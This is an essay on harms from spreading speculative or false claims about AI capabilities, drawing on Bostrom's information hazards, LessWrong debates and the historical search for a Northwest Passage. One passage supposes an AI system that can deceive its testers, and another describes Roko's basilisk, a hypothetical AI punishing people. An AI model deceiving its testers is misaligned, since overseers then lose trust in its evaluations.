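# Harms from publicising speculative or false beliefs about AI capabilities

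## Information hazards and the harm done by false claims

A claim about what a technology can do may cause harm whether or not it is true, because people act on it. A government that hears of a rival's new weapon may start its own programme before anyone has shown that the weapon exists. Similarly, a firm may dismiss staff because it expects a machine to take over their work, even if nobody has shown that the machine works.

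People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system's capabilities (what it can do, as distinct from what people use it for) before outsiders can test them. Some of these claims are false, in that they were untrue when made, whether or not the author knew it. Others are speculative, because the evidence available at the time did not settle them.

### What counts as an information hazard

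Harm from publishing is usually called an "information hazard", but strictly speaking the term excludes false claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He listed about thirty kinds, with examples ranging from the blueprint of a bomb to the ending of a film. He did not try to assess how common or serious these hazards are compared with the benefits of information, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore them.

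Three of the kinds of information hazard Bostrom describes are relevant to claims about technology. One is the idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk even without the details needed to carry it out. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, because a well-prepared team that has the idea can work out the rest. He adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it.

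An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to an idea that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, so a government that constantly talks about defending itself against viral attacks may lead him to consider them. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

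An ideological hazard arises when information combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. Bostrom imagines that Bob believes a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands, but does not know that it commands people to drink sea water. Telling Bob about this command would harm him, even though the information is true, because he would obey it.

Bob's case fits awkwardly within a definition limited to true information. The harm depends on a falsehood, and the case meets the definition only because the sentence that reaches Bob is a true report of a false instruction. Many claims about AI could meet it in the same way. The sentence "A laboratory has announced that its system can do this" may be true even if the system cannot do it, and people who trust the laboratory will act on the announcement either way.

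The word "risk" broadens the concept further. According to an explainer by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, something can be an information hazard even if it has caused no harm and never will. For example, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count even if the technology turns out to be safe. Convergence Analysis recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, to avoid labelling all of biology an information hazard.

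### Why Bostrom set falsehood aside

Bostrom left out false information because he thought many of its harms were obvious. He gave the example of false information that persuades people that a carcinogenic drug is safe, or that a safe drug is carcinogenic. Such harms occur because the belief is false, they fall mostly on the people who hold it, and a timely correction prevents most of them.

A false claim that inspires action can do as much harm as a true one. For example, a government may hear a false report that a rival is close to building a new weapon, and set out to build one first. Its programme costs as much and endangers as many people as it would if the report were true, and most of those people never heard the report. A correction may come too late to matter, because by then the programme has staff, a budget and some results, which may be worth having.

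Bostrom's own paper contains a case of this sort. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear turned out to be unfounded, although Bostrom judges it reasonable on the information available when the project began. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought that this reason had justified his decision to join, but he blamed himself for not reconsidering once it was clear that Hitler had failed to get the bomb and that the Allies could defeat Germany without one. Bostrom tells the story to show what basic physics can lead to. It also shows that a mistaken belief about a rival's capability helped to produce a real bomb, even though nobody involved had lied or been foolish.

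Few false claims have done as much harm as the prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing, which the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit retells in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that the dead would return with finer herds and expel the British if the living first slaughtered their own animals and got rid of their grain. Kulveit says, without giving a source, that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. The survivors had to ask the colonisers for help. The prophecy was not solely responsible, because an epidemic of cattle disease had made it more believable and would have killed some of the herds anyway. People in less trouble might not have listened.

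Acting on a false belief can also do good. Bostrom uses the term "de-biasing hazard" for the risk that information will correct a useful error. Entrepreneurs, inventors and young academics may overestimate their chances of success. If their work benefits everyone else, society gains from their unrealistic hopes, and accurate forecasts would deprive it of some inventions. Bostrom offers this as a possibility and does not measure it, but it is enough to rule out treating every exaggerated claim as purely harmful.

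### The fork hazard argument

A more direct treatment of unproven claims came in January 2023 from jimrandomh (2023), in *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of reasoning and AI risk. Information that really is hazardous is fairly rare, the pseudonymous author wrote. Far more often somebody has an idea, does not know whether it is true, suspects that it is false, and knows that it would be hazardous if it were true. An untested insight into how to build a dangerous technology is the standard example. The post calls such a claim a fork hazard, and gives an argument for keeping quiet about it:

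1. The claim is either false or hazardous.
2. If it is false, spreading it is at least mildly bad.
3. If it is hazardous, spreading it is bad for an entirely different reason.
4. So one should not spread it.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. If silence is better whether the claim is true or false, it is better at any probability. The author allowed some exceptions for false claims, because wrong ideas sometimes inspire better ones and somebody might want to circulate fake nuclear weapon designs to mislead would-be builders.

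The post was mainly about terminology. People who meet a fork hazard tend to treat it as a proven hazard, since they lose little by not repeating a probable falsehood. Onlookers then wrongly infer that the claim must be true, or that the person keeping quiet about it is foolish enough to believe it. jimrandomh had seen both mistakes over Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Another participant remarked that this episode is the only thing many outsiders think they know about LessWrong. Saying "fork hazard" or "infohazardous if true" makes clear that the speaker vouches only for the conditional. One reader proposed "conditional infohazard" instead. Another liked that too, but thought it might often be best to say "infohazard if true (but probably false)". Someone defending "conditional" replied that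 the qualification should come early in the phrase, before the listener has assumed that the danger is real.

The argument is a weaker guide to conduct than it looks. Its opening premise leaves out true claims that are harmless or useful. A report that an AI system can deceive its testers might help a criminal, but it would certainly help the testers. The premise about hazardous truths goes further than Bostrom, who held that the benefits of information often outweigh its real hazards.

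A commenter on the post disputed the premise about falsehood, arguing that an idea can do the damage of an information hazard without being true. The commenter's example was the Northwest Passage. Belief in a trade route to Asia around the north of America led many European expeditions to search for one, though no usable route existed. The commenter thought that, with so much excitement about AI, an idea for a new capability could likewise do harm even if it did not work, by inspiring other people to try something similar.

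This matters more if, as jimrandomh remarked elsewhere in the thread, ideas for the architecture of general AI (AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work) nearly always turn out not to work. Most claims of this kind would then be false, and the case for silence would rest largely on how bad it is to spread a falsehood. The post's only estimate of that harm is the word "mildly", which understates what a false belief did to the Xhosa.

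A reply pointed out, however, that the failed searches for the Passage led to better maps of the region and other benefits, so their net effect on society is unclear. If spreading a false claim can do more good than harm, silence is no longer better in both the true and the false case, and the decision again depends on how likely the claim is to be true.

The thread then turned to who had lost out from the voyages. One participant said the funders had, because they got a poor return. Another asked how anyone could know what the funders thought. The first conceded that they might have been happy, but still expected that people who fail to find what they are looking for are usually disappointed. The final comment was that stated reasons are often not the real ones, especially for speculative investments, which usually have several motives. No one produced a document, and the exchange settles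 nothing about the Passage. The point about motives still matters, because a backer who wanted prestige or fishing grounds, and who talked about Asia to raise money, might have sent the ships anyway.

### Whether falsehoods need a term of their own

In early 2020, Convergence Analysis considered "memetic hazard" as a name for harm from ideas in general, whether true or false. A LessWrong commenter objected that people already used the phrase for information that harms the person who learns it, so a new meaning would cause confusion for years. The commenter also argued that the wider category was probably not worth naming, because most people agree that falsehoods are bad and know how they cause harm.

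The complaint about confusion was fair, and the organisation dropped the phrase. In *Memetic downside risks*, Aird (2020) proposed a different concept, the risk of unintended harm from the way ideas change as people copy, alter and select them. He wrote that ideas may drift towards simplicity, salience, usefulness or perceived usefulness. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs is an example. A contributor to the Convergence Analysis discussion had criticised the theory for ignoring exceptions, then read Maslow's original paper and found caveats that the popular version had lost: Maslow had called the theory somewhat speculative, in need of testing, and subject to exceptions.

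That example answers the second complaint better than a definition could. Saying that "falsehoods are bad" doesn't help an author who published a carefully hedged speculation that had become a flat, false assertion by the time it reached the public on its third retelling.

Readers raised the question again in the comments on the fork hazard post. One observed that a lot of false information is hazardous, especially deliberate misinformation. Another asked whether "infohazard" should cover both true and false information, with "verified infohazard" for the true cases. It seems simpler to keep Bostrom's definition and to say "false claim" or "speculative claim" where those terms apply.

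### Prophecies that change their own truth

Some claims are hard to classify as true or false because acting on them changes whether they are true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) illustrates this with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932 when a rumour starts that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour line up to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the picture true.

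Merton noted that such errors are hard to correct, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's closed doors as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error". He also applied the idea to war. When two nations believe that a war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" move with a "defensive" one, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring the war about.

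A footnote in the same essay names the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating, in which the prediction changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Such a prediction can fail without having been false when it was made. For example, a forecast of a water shortage may persuade a town to save water. If the reservoir is full by autumn, the forecast will look mistaken, although it may have been right at the time and served its purpose as a warning.

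In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a survey of the research, Biggs (2011) tightened Merton's concept by setting two conditions. The belief must lead to behaviour that makes reality conform to it, and at least some of the people involved must misunderstand this and think the belief merely reflected the facts. The belief need not be false at the start, because sometimes there is no fact yet for it to contradict. For example, when police attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was violent beforehand. For Biggs, the belief created the violence if the crowd would have gone home had the police believed otherwise and held back.

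Most harm from false claims does not fit this definition, and Biggs calls it a truism that false beliefs have real consequences. Belief in a Northwest Passage sent ships into the ice but did not open a trade route. Investment bubbles lie somewhere in between, because the belief behind a bubble seems to be confirmed for a while but finally proves false, whereas a bank run makes the belief behind it come true. In Boston after the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors 40 per cent in 90 days, and soon 50 per cent in 45 days, supposedly from buying international postal reply coupons where they were cheap and exchanging them where they were expensive. He never tried to make these trades. He paid early investors with later investors' money, which made the promise credible and brought in more money.

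Errors can also spread when nobody is cheating. Bostrom describes drivers on their way to a music festival who reach a junction where the signs have been vandalised. Each has a dim memory of the route that is right two times out of three. The first two drivers turn right. The third remembers that the way is left, but thinks two people are less likely to be wrong than one, and so turns right too. Everyone behind does the same. One time in nine, the first two drivers are both wrong and everyone follows them. If thick fog had hidden the cars in front, each driver would have relied on memory and about two thirds would have arrived. The same reasoning could apply to ministries or companies that start a programme because others have started one. Ten programmes look like ten independent judgements that the goal is reachable, but eight of them may have just followed the first two.

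### Questions to ask of each case

Calling a claim false says little about how much harm it did, or whether it did any. Five questions help to separate the possibilities:

1. Who published the claim, and on what evidence?
2. Who acted on it, and what did they do?
3. What did the action cost, and what did it yield?
4. How did the error come to light?
5. What would people have done if nobody had published the claim?

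Whether a claim was justified should be judged by the evidence available when it was made. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at the time, even though it turned out to be unfounded, and a claim that later proved correct may have been a guess. It also matters whether the people who acted on a claim had read the original or a version without its caveats, because an author has much more influence over the wording of a paper than over later newspaper articles about it.

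The harms and benefits of a false claim often fall on different people. The backers of a voyage prompted by a false claim may lose their money while mapmakers learn of a new coastline, so a single verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" hides who was harmed. A claim that anyone can check next week also does less damage than one that takes a decade and a fleet to refute. Sometimes no error comes to light, because acting on the claim made it true or prevented the event it predicted.

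The last question, about the counterfactual, is the hardest. Biggs applies it to one of Merton's own examples. Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. He asks whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if only that belief had changed. The belief caused the poor schooling only if the answer is yes. The same test applies to a government that cites a rival's progress in its budget request, or to a company that cites AI when it cuts jobs.

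Researchers can sometimes test directly whether a belief caused an outcome. In a well-known experiment, psychologists picked pupils at random, told their teacher that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. Any difference had to come from the teacher's belief. Ponzi's scheme serves as a natural experiment because reply coupons could not have generated the returns. Expeditions and arms programmes rarely allow such clean tests, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: whether the plans were older than the claim, whether people who never heard the claim did the same thing, and whether those who acted on it stopped once they learned that it was wrong.

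## Objections to the idea of information hazards

Critics of the idea of information hazards mostly accept that true information can do harm, but they dispute who gets hurt and whether keeping quiet makes anyone safer. Many of them work on AI risk and had seen colleagues use the term. They were writing about true information, so some of their objections are weaker and others stronger when applied to false claims.

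### Whether the term hides a conflict

In December 2021 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that heavy use of the term "information hazard" is evidence that the people involved have conflicting interests. She sorted 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper by the examples he gave. Twelve clearly involved adversaries, such as a burglar who learns where a family keeps its money. Another nine sometimes or arguably involved adversaries, or involved people with diverging interests. The remaining twelve mostly depended on human irrationality, as when a viewer enjoys a film less because they know how it ends.

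Taylor admitted that counting examples proves little, because the selection might be biased, so she added a standard result from decision theory. Suppose someone must choose an act *a* without knowing which state of the world *w* is the real one, and *u(w, a)* is how good the result would be. Without further information, the best result this person can expect is

max over *a* of Σ P(*w*) *u(w, a)*, summed over *w*.

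Someone who first learns a true fact *o* can pick the best act for each fact that might turn up, and so expects

Σ P(*o*) × [max over *a* of Σ P(*w* | *o*) *u(w, a)*], summed over *w* inside the brackets and over *o* outside.

An ideally rational person can't expect to lose by learning a fact, because they can still do whatever they would have done without it. The fact may, however, mislead them on a particular occasion.

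Taylor then looked for a case in which learning something true harms people who share a goal. In Taylor's example, Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. They know of only one café nearby, so they both go there. If they both see a billboard for a second café, they may choose differently and miss each other. Even this example works only if the cafés are about equally good, since both would go to a clearly better one.

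She concluded that when one person keeps information from another, supposedly for the other's own good, there is probably a conflict that nobody is admitting. Cult leaders, for example, tell followers that they are not ready for certain truths. She advised working out who loses from the concealment.

Bostrom could accept most of this. He discusses adversarial risks at length, including the case of a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that the person keeping the secret is wrong. A family, for example, has good reason not to tell burglars where its money is. Bostrom shares some of Taylor's suspicion, too. He notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders. Kantrowitz argued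 that a country that unilaterally chose openness, at least in peacetime, would end up militarily stronger.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a LessWrong post whose author names Taylor as the main influence, takes the suspicion much further. It starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and the claim that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody knows how it works. It concludes that a secret shared by a few people is "basically just a power play", and that anyone who knows one should broadcast it after some responsible disclosure process with the local government. The claim about universal knowledge is hard to accept, because smallpox would not become harmless if everyone had its genetic sequence. A reviewer who rejected parts of the reasoning still favoured responsible disclosure, arguing that nobody can judge alone whether others could contain a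 danger. But telling the government first is a poor precaution if the fear is that a government will start a weapons programme because of a rumour.

Taylor's argument is much weaker when the information is false, because her proof assumes that the person learns something true. Someone who believes a false report has the wrong probabilities and may well do worse than if they had heard nothing. A hiker who mistakenly tells a friend that a bridge is safe can endanger him without any conflict between them. It is still sensible to ask who gains from silence, since a company might dismiss reports about its AI system as speculative and alarming mainly because they would hurt sales.

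### Yudkowsky's narrower definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed in July 2022 that people should use the word "infohazard" only for information that the hearer would rather not hear, such as the ending of a half-read novel. He favoured a different word, first "sociohazard" and later "exfohazard", for information that society would be better off without, such as a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method might even benefit the average person, who could sell it. Yudkowsky thought that "infohazard" had acquired "strange and mystical connotations" from the first kind of case, and he did not want people to carry them over to the second, which is a much more ordinary danger.

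Readers replied that Bostrom's definition already covers harm to others, and that changing an established term would cause needless confusion. One added that harm to society is the more important and more common sense, so the other sense should get the new word, perhaps "cognitohazard". The readers have the better case on how the term should be used.

Another reader objected that the broad definition covers almost anything somebody wants to hide. News that a priest abused children twenty years ago would distress his congregation, so his church could call the news an information hazard and be technically correct, but listeners would take this to mean that everyone was better off not knowing. A new word would not prevent this. As someone else in the discussion pointed out, wrongdoers would switch to whichever word sounded best. It helps more to insist that anyone who uses the term explain who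 would be harmed and how.

Who gets hurt matters for false claims too. The Xhosa prophecy ruined the people who believed it, so persuading them to doubt it would have protected them. Public doubt about a false report of a rival's weapon achieves nothing unless the officials who control the budget share it.

### Claims that nobody can check

Calling an untested idea an information hazard usually implies that the idea works and that sharing it would be dangerous. People who haven't been told the idea can't test either claim. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) described the effects he had seen this have among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He at first favoured secrecy, but experience turned him against it except in unusual cases.

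Beren argued that claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look both powerful and responsible, and that nobody can show otherwise while the idea stays secret. He compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset. A person may gain status this way without having an idea at all. Leaders can also say that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share, and so avoid defending it.

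Beren thinks that most of these ideas are "big, if true", and that most are not true. He recalls many occasions when people told him they had thought of something that might substantially advance AI. When they finally explained it, he recognised an idea that had been in the published literature for several years, with very mixed results. He gives no names or numbers, so his account shows that this happens but not how often.

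He would therefore let people call an idea an information hazard only when strong evidence shows that it meets four conditions:

1. It advances AI capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It has no bearing on safety.

In December 2023, a LessWrong user called Noosphere89 shared the essay as *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. A reader objected to the title, saying that Beren had shown at most that people overuse the concept, and that it is generally very hard to decide in each case whether the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms. Noosphere89 changed the title. The objection is fair, and Beren would probably agree with it, since he opens the essay by saying that true information hazards exist and that someone who finds a way to train AI systems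 a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

The same readers disagreed about whether a single idea can matter enough to be worth hiding. Some said that a few compact ideas open up a field and that applying them is comparatively straightforward. Their main example was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which seems to have surprised nearly everyone, whereas several groups were close to inventing the transistor. Others answered that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, and that engineers would soon have found ways to correct errors in digital messages without Shannon. They added that modern AI had advanced largely through more computing power and data, with theory lagging behind. If they are right, hiding an idea usually delays its discovery only briefly. The readers did not settle the question, but it matters less for false claims, because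 people may pursue an idea that isn't brilliant or even workable.

Beren's conditions are also poorly suited to speculative or false claims. A speculative idea cannot meet them until somebody tests it, which may mean building the thing that people fear, and a false idea will never meet them. The conditions would usefully stop people gaining status from untested secrets, but they would not help an author whose mistaken claim might start an expensive race.

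Extending the concept of information hazards to false claims strengthens this objection more than any of the earlier ones. Someone with a true idea might have earned some respect by publishing it, but someone who keeps a false idea secret can earn the same respect without deserving it, and may also go on believing the idea.

### Suppression that spreads the claim: Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to build it. He meant this as a reason not to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, and mentioned that one person had had terrible nightmares about the possibility. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for several years.

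The ban made the argument famous. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, an anonymous wiki editor added the episode to an article about LessWrong a few months later, and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the site's users believed the argument. The account grew into a separate article on RationalWiki, whose editors mistakenly thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans rather than criticising them. The ban stopped LessWrong users from correcting this on their own site, and for several years RationalWiki remained the main source. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* ran an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

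A commenter answering the question *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) blamed Google for the story's spread, because it ranked RationalWiki highly at the time and journalists who looked up LessWrong found the story there and repeated it. According to the Alignment Forum article, the publications that reported that users took the basilisk seriously offered no evidence except the moderators' actions.

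Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He feared that some unknown variant might work, and since reading about the idea could benefit nobody, he thought it didn't matter how likely it was to be true. This is close to the fork hazard argument, which compares spreading a claim with not spreading it. A moderator no longer has that choice once people have read a post, because deleting it may spread the claim further.

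Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression risks more than embarrassment, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. This matters even more when the claim is false. If a government visibly tries to hide a mistaken report about a new weapon, its rivals may take the secrecy as evidence that the weapon works, even though no other evidence exists.

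Generalising from the basilisk requires care, since the Alignment Forum article itself calls it an isolated and unusual incident. People hear about failed attempts at suppression but seldom about successful ones. In a later LessWrong discussion, a participant pointed out that Reddit's moderators can remove comments without informing the writer, and claimed that its technology forum had automatically removed posts about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Roko's post might have been forgotten if Yudkowsky had deleted it without comment or left it alone. The objection also hardly applies to an author who decides not to publish in the first place, because there is no deletion for people to notice.

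### Secrecy and the correction of errors

When Yudkowsky deleted the discussion of Roko's basilisk, he also deleted the arguments against it. Other users had generally rejected Roko's argument, objecting that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for their past decisions. In 2014 Yudkowsky reluctantly published this objection and some others, but held further objections back in case his reasoning had a flaw. He believed that experts on such hazards should not explain why a proposal fails, since somebody might repair it. This makes some sense if a repaired version could be dangerous, but if no version works, the people best able to refute the claim will have left it unrefuted without preventing any harm.

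Secrecy also keeps authors from discovering their own mistakes. Beren observed that people who think an idea is dangerous often don't test it or search the literature properly, because they don't intend to pursue it. Even a proper search might not help, because failures are hard to publish, and an idea that looks new may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Someone who had tried it could say so at once, but only if the author described the idea.

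One compromise is to show the idea to a small group of trusted people. Beren answers that the group would soon have too much to read, and that most insights come from people nobody would have thought to include, such as Einstein when he worked in a Swiss patent office. This is a good argument against confining a whole field to insiders, but a weaker one against asking a few knowledgeable readers to check a single claim, because they only have to find the mistake. Their judgement of the danger will still depend on who they are, since even senior biosecurity professionals differ over what counts as an information hazard.

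When a claim is false, the strongest objection to staying silent about it is that it may go uncorrected. Silence at least keeps a true danger from spreading, but it may preserve a false belief that causes harm. Bostrom made a similar point about true information, writing that when the danger lies in knowing only part of the truth, the best response may be to provide more information. For example, someone who has heard only that a rival is building a powerful AI system would be better off also hearing how weak the evidence is.

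Bostrom also urges caution about even well-meant exceptions to openness. He argues that norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are precious but fragile, and may not survive if people make exceptions whenever it suits them. If researchers hide claims they consider dangerous, fewer people may believe them when they say a claim is false.

However, open discussion can only correct errors that somebody is able to check. Programmers can test a claim about a publicly available AI model in an afternoon, but they can't test one about a system that a company keeps to itself, or about a weapons programme in another country. Publishing such a claim may lead many people to believe it long before anyone can refute it.

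## The search for a Northwest Passage

The Northwest Passage is a real sea route from the Atlantic to the Pacific around the north of America. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen took a small ship through it between 1903 and 1906, spending three winters in the Arctic on the way. In their exchange about fork hazards, LessWrong users cited the false claim that merchant ships could easily reach Asia by such a route. Some promoters and mapmakers also placed a channel well over a thousand kilometres south of Amundsen's route, where none exists.

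*Apocryphal Voyages to the Northwest Coast of America* (Wagner, 1931) traces the belief in a Northwest Passage to the 1530s, when the mapmaker Gemma Frisius drew a strait north of America on a globe. By about 1540, people were telling stories of Portuguese ships that had sailed through it to China. Martin Frobisher led an English search in 1576, and others followed for about half a century. They found only a network of channels in the north-east, but Wagner remarks that this was always just enough to tempt the next explorer.

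Reports of a passage did not always attract investors. Michael Lok, a merchant who had helped organise Frobisher's voyages, probably lost much of his money on such ventures. In 1596 he reported that he had met an old Greek pilot in Venice, Juan de Fuca, who claimed to have entered a broad strait on the Pacific coast at about 47° north. Lok asked friends in England for £100 to bring the pilot over. They replied that everyone liked the plan but the money was not ready. Wagner thinks that Fuca was a real person, that the voyage never happened, and that Lok may have made up much of the story himself.

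### A letter from an imaginary admiral

In April and June 1708, the London magazine *Monthly Miscellany, or Memoirs for the Curious* printed a letter from "Admiral Bartholomew de Fonte". In the story, Fonte leaves Peru in 1640 with four ships because the Spanish court has heard that New Englanders are looking for the passage. He enters a river on the Pacific coast at 53° north, crosses several lakes, and passes eight waterfalls with a combined drop of 32 feet. Far inland he meets a ship from Boston. He decides to treat its crew as fur traders and pays the captain 1,000 pieces of eight for his charts.

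*Fonte, Bartholomew de* (Ireland, 1966) found no reliable evidence for either the admiral or the voyage. Wagner points out that Spain never had an admiral of Mexico and Peru and would not have sent an expedition to that coast from Lima. Nearly all the place names in the early part of the story appear in a travel book William Dampier had published in 1697. Ireland attributes the letter to James Petiver, who edited or owned the magazine. Wagner thought Daniel Defoe was more likely to be the author, and called the letter a skit in the manner of *Gulliver's Travels*. If it was a skit, the author may not have meant anyone to act on it.

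At the end of the letter, one of Fonte's captains reports that there is no way through from the Atlantic by Davis Strait, and the admiral goes home "having found that there was no Passage into the South Sea" (the Pacific). Believers paid more attention to the ship from Boston, which could hardly have met ships from Peru unless water connected the two oceans. Readers can still miss this denial. *Ending the Search for the Mythical Passage of Admiral Fonte*, Tovell's study of the Spanish surveys, says that Fonte concluded there was obviously a passage across the continent.

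### Arthur Dobbs and Hudson Bay

The letter attracted little notice until Arthur Dobbs, a wealthy member of the Irish Parliament, took it up. He had been campaigning for years by then, and in 1730 and 1731 had tried to interest the South Sea Company, which was whaling in Davis Strait, in a search for the passage. According to Payne's (1996) review of *Voyages in Search of a Northwest Passage*, an edition of the expedition records by William Barr and Glyndwr Williams, Dobbs never visited Hudson Bay, but he had read explorers' accounts of its tides, whales and ice and took them as signs of another ocean to the west.

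Dobbs also wanted Britain to find the passage first and objected to the Hudson's Bay Company's trading monopoly, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Christopher Middleton North-West Passage expedition 1741–42*. He had at first tried to work with the Company, as Payne notes in a review of the edition's first volume, but it showed little interest in exploring. Dobbs concluded that the monopoly had to end because other merchants would pay for a search only if they could trade in the region.

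In June 1741 the Royal Navy sent two ships under Christopher Middleton, a former Company captain. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography calls this the first naval expedition to leave England in search of the passage, and says Dobbs largely wrote its instructions. Middleton found no way through, but he did not fully explore an inlet called Wager Bay. Dobbs accused him of falsifying his records to protect the Company. The Manitoba Historical Society counts eight books and pamphlets in the quarrel, five by Middleton and three by Dobbs. Middleton had missed another inlet but was mostly right. He still remained underemployed until 1748, when the Admiralty put him on half pay.

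In 1744 Dobbs published an abstract of the Fonte letter in *An account of the countries adjoining to Hudson's Bay*, alongside his attack on Middleton. On the title page he promised colonies, trade and damage to the French fur business. He had some reservations about the letter, but wrote that it had "all the Appearance of being authentick" (quoted by McMaster University Library) and that it made a navigable passage from Hudson Bay to California "plain". In 1745 Parliament offered £20,000 to the owners of the first British ship to find a passage through Hudson Strait to the Pacific.

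Dobbs then persuaded a group of investors to pay for an expedition in return for a share of any reward. They bought two ships, the *Dobbs Galley* and the *California*, and fitted them out for two seasons. The crews spent the winter of 1746–47 near York Factory, a Company trading post, where fresh food ran short and scurvy broke out. The captains, William Moor and Francis Smith, quarrelled with their officers and with each other. In the summer they found that Wager Bay had no outlet to the west.

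Dobbs and his supporters answered that the passage might start from Chesterfield Inlet or Repulse Bay instead. They could propose another inlet as long as one remained unexplored, so no single voyage could prove them wrong. But by this time few other people believed them, and the matter largely lapsed after a parliamentary inquiry in 1749. In 1818 Parliament repealed the reward, 88 years before Amundsen completed the passage.

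### The letter on the map

Joseph-Nicolas Delisle, a French astronomer who spent 21 years in Russia, received a manuscript of the letter from London in 1739. He explains in *New Maps of the Discoveries of Admiral De Fonte* (1753) that he used it to fill the gap between Russian discoveries in the North Pacific and English ones around Hudson Bay. Philippe Buache, geographer to the French king, drew the map, and Delisle presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 8 April 1750.

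The published versions also showed a huge "Sea of the West" in the interior of North America. Delisle attributed it to manuscripts by his late half-brother Guillaume, the most admired mapmaker of the time, who had never put the sea on a printed map. Wagner seriously doubted this attribution and suspected Delisle and Buache of exploiting Guillaume's reputation.

Delisle also sensibly recommended that mapmakers publish their sources and explain why they preferred some to others. Since the letter was in print, anyone could compare it with his maps. In 1753 the London mapmaker John Green pointed out that the June 1752 version put Fonte's river at 63° north, whereas the letter put it at 53°. He thought the river had obviously been moved to make room for the Sea of the West. By then Delisle had issued a new map with the river at about 53°, and blamed Buache for the earlier one. Green dismissed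 the stories of Fonte and Fuca as fictions or forgeries, and the leading French mapmakers also refused to follow Delisle. Delisle's maps still became very popular, which Wagner attributes to Guillaume's fame and the interest Dobbs had created.

The armchair geographers had defenders both in their own time and later. In *A journey from armchair to ice-ridden seas*, a review of Glyn Williams's history *Voyages of Delusion*, Driver asks whether they deserve less condescension. Delisle judged his sources badly, but he at least told readers what they were.

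The only apparent confirmation of Fonte's voyage came from Antonio de Ulloa, a Spanish naval officer, who wrote in 1753 that he vaguely remembered reading a similar account in South America about ten years earlier. Wagner suspects that Ulloa had seen a copy of the London letter, which Spanish diplomats would have routinely sent home. If so, believers who cited Ulloa as confirmation were relying on the same letter.

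In 1757, Andrés Marcos Burriel, a Jesuit who directed the Spanish royal archives, published a book in Madrid with an appendix that translated the letter into Spanish and refuted it in detail. He had searched the naval archives in three cities and found no trace of Fonte. Tovell reports that the English, French, German and Dutch editions all left the appendix out. Spain was known for hiding its discoveries, so people elsewhere took the apparent silence of Spanish scholars as evidence that the voyage was real. Those who did see the critique could suspect a cover story. Benjamin Franklin believed the letter, and thought it had "none of the features of fiction".

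### The surveys of the Pacific coast

Spain wanted to know whether a passage existed because an English fleet could use one to reach Spain's poorly defended settlements in California. In 1776 the Spanish government heard that James Cook would be looking for the passage and might win the £20,000, so it ordered its own expedition, which followed much of Cook's route along the Alaskan coast in 1779 and found no opening. Neither government had to believe that a passage was likely before sending ships, and Spain's fear of what would happen if Cook found one was enough reason to act.

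Further surveys followed in the 1790s, after Spain seized British fur-trading ships at Nootka Sound, on what is now Vancouver Island, and the two countries nearly went to war. The viceroy of Mexico, Revillagigedo, placed Fonte's discoveries in an "area of dreams", but he needed accurate maps for the boundary negotiations. Tovell says that the Spanish wanted above all to confirm that no passage existed.

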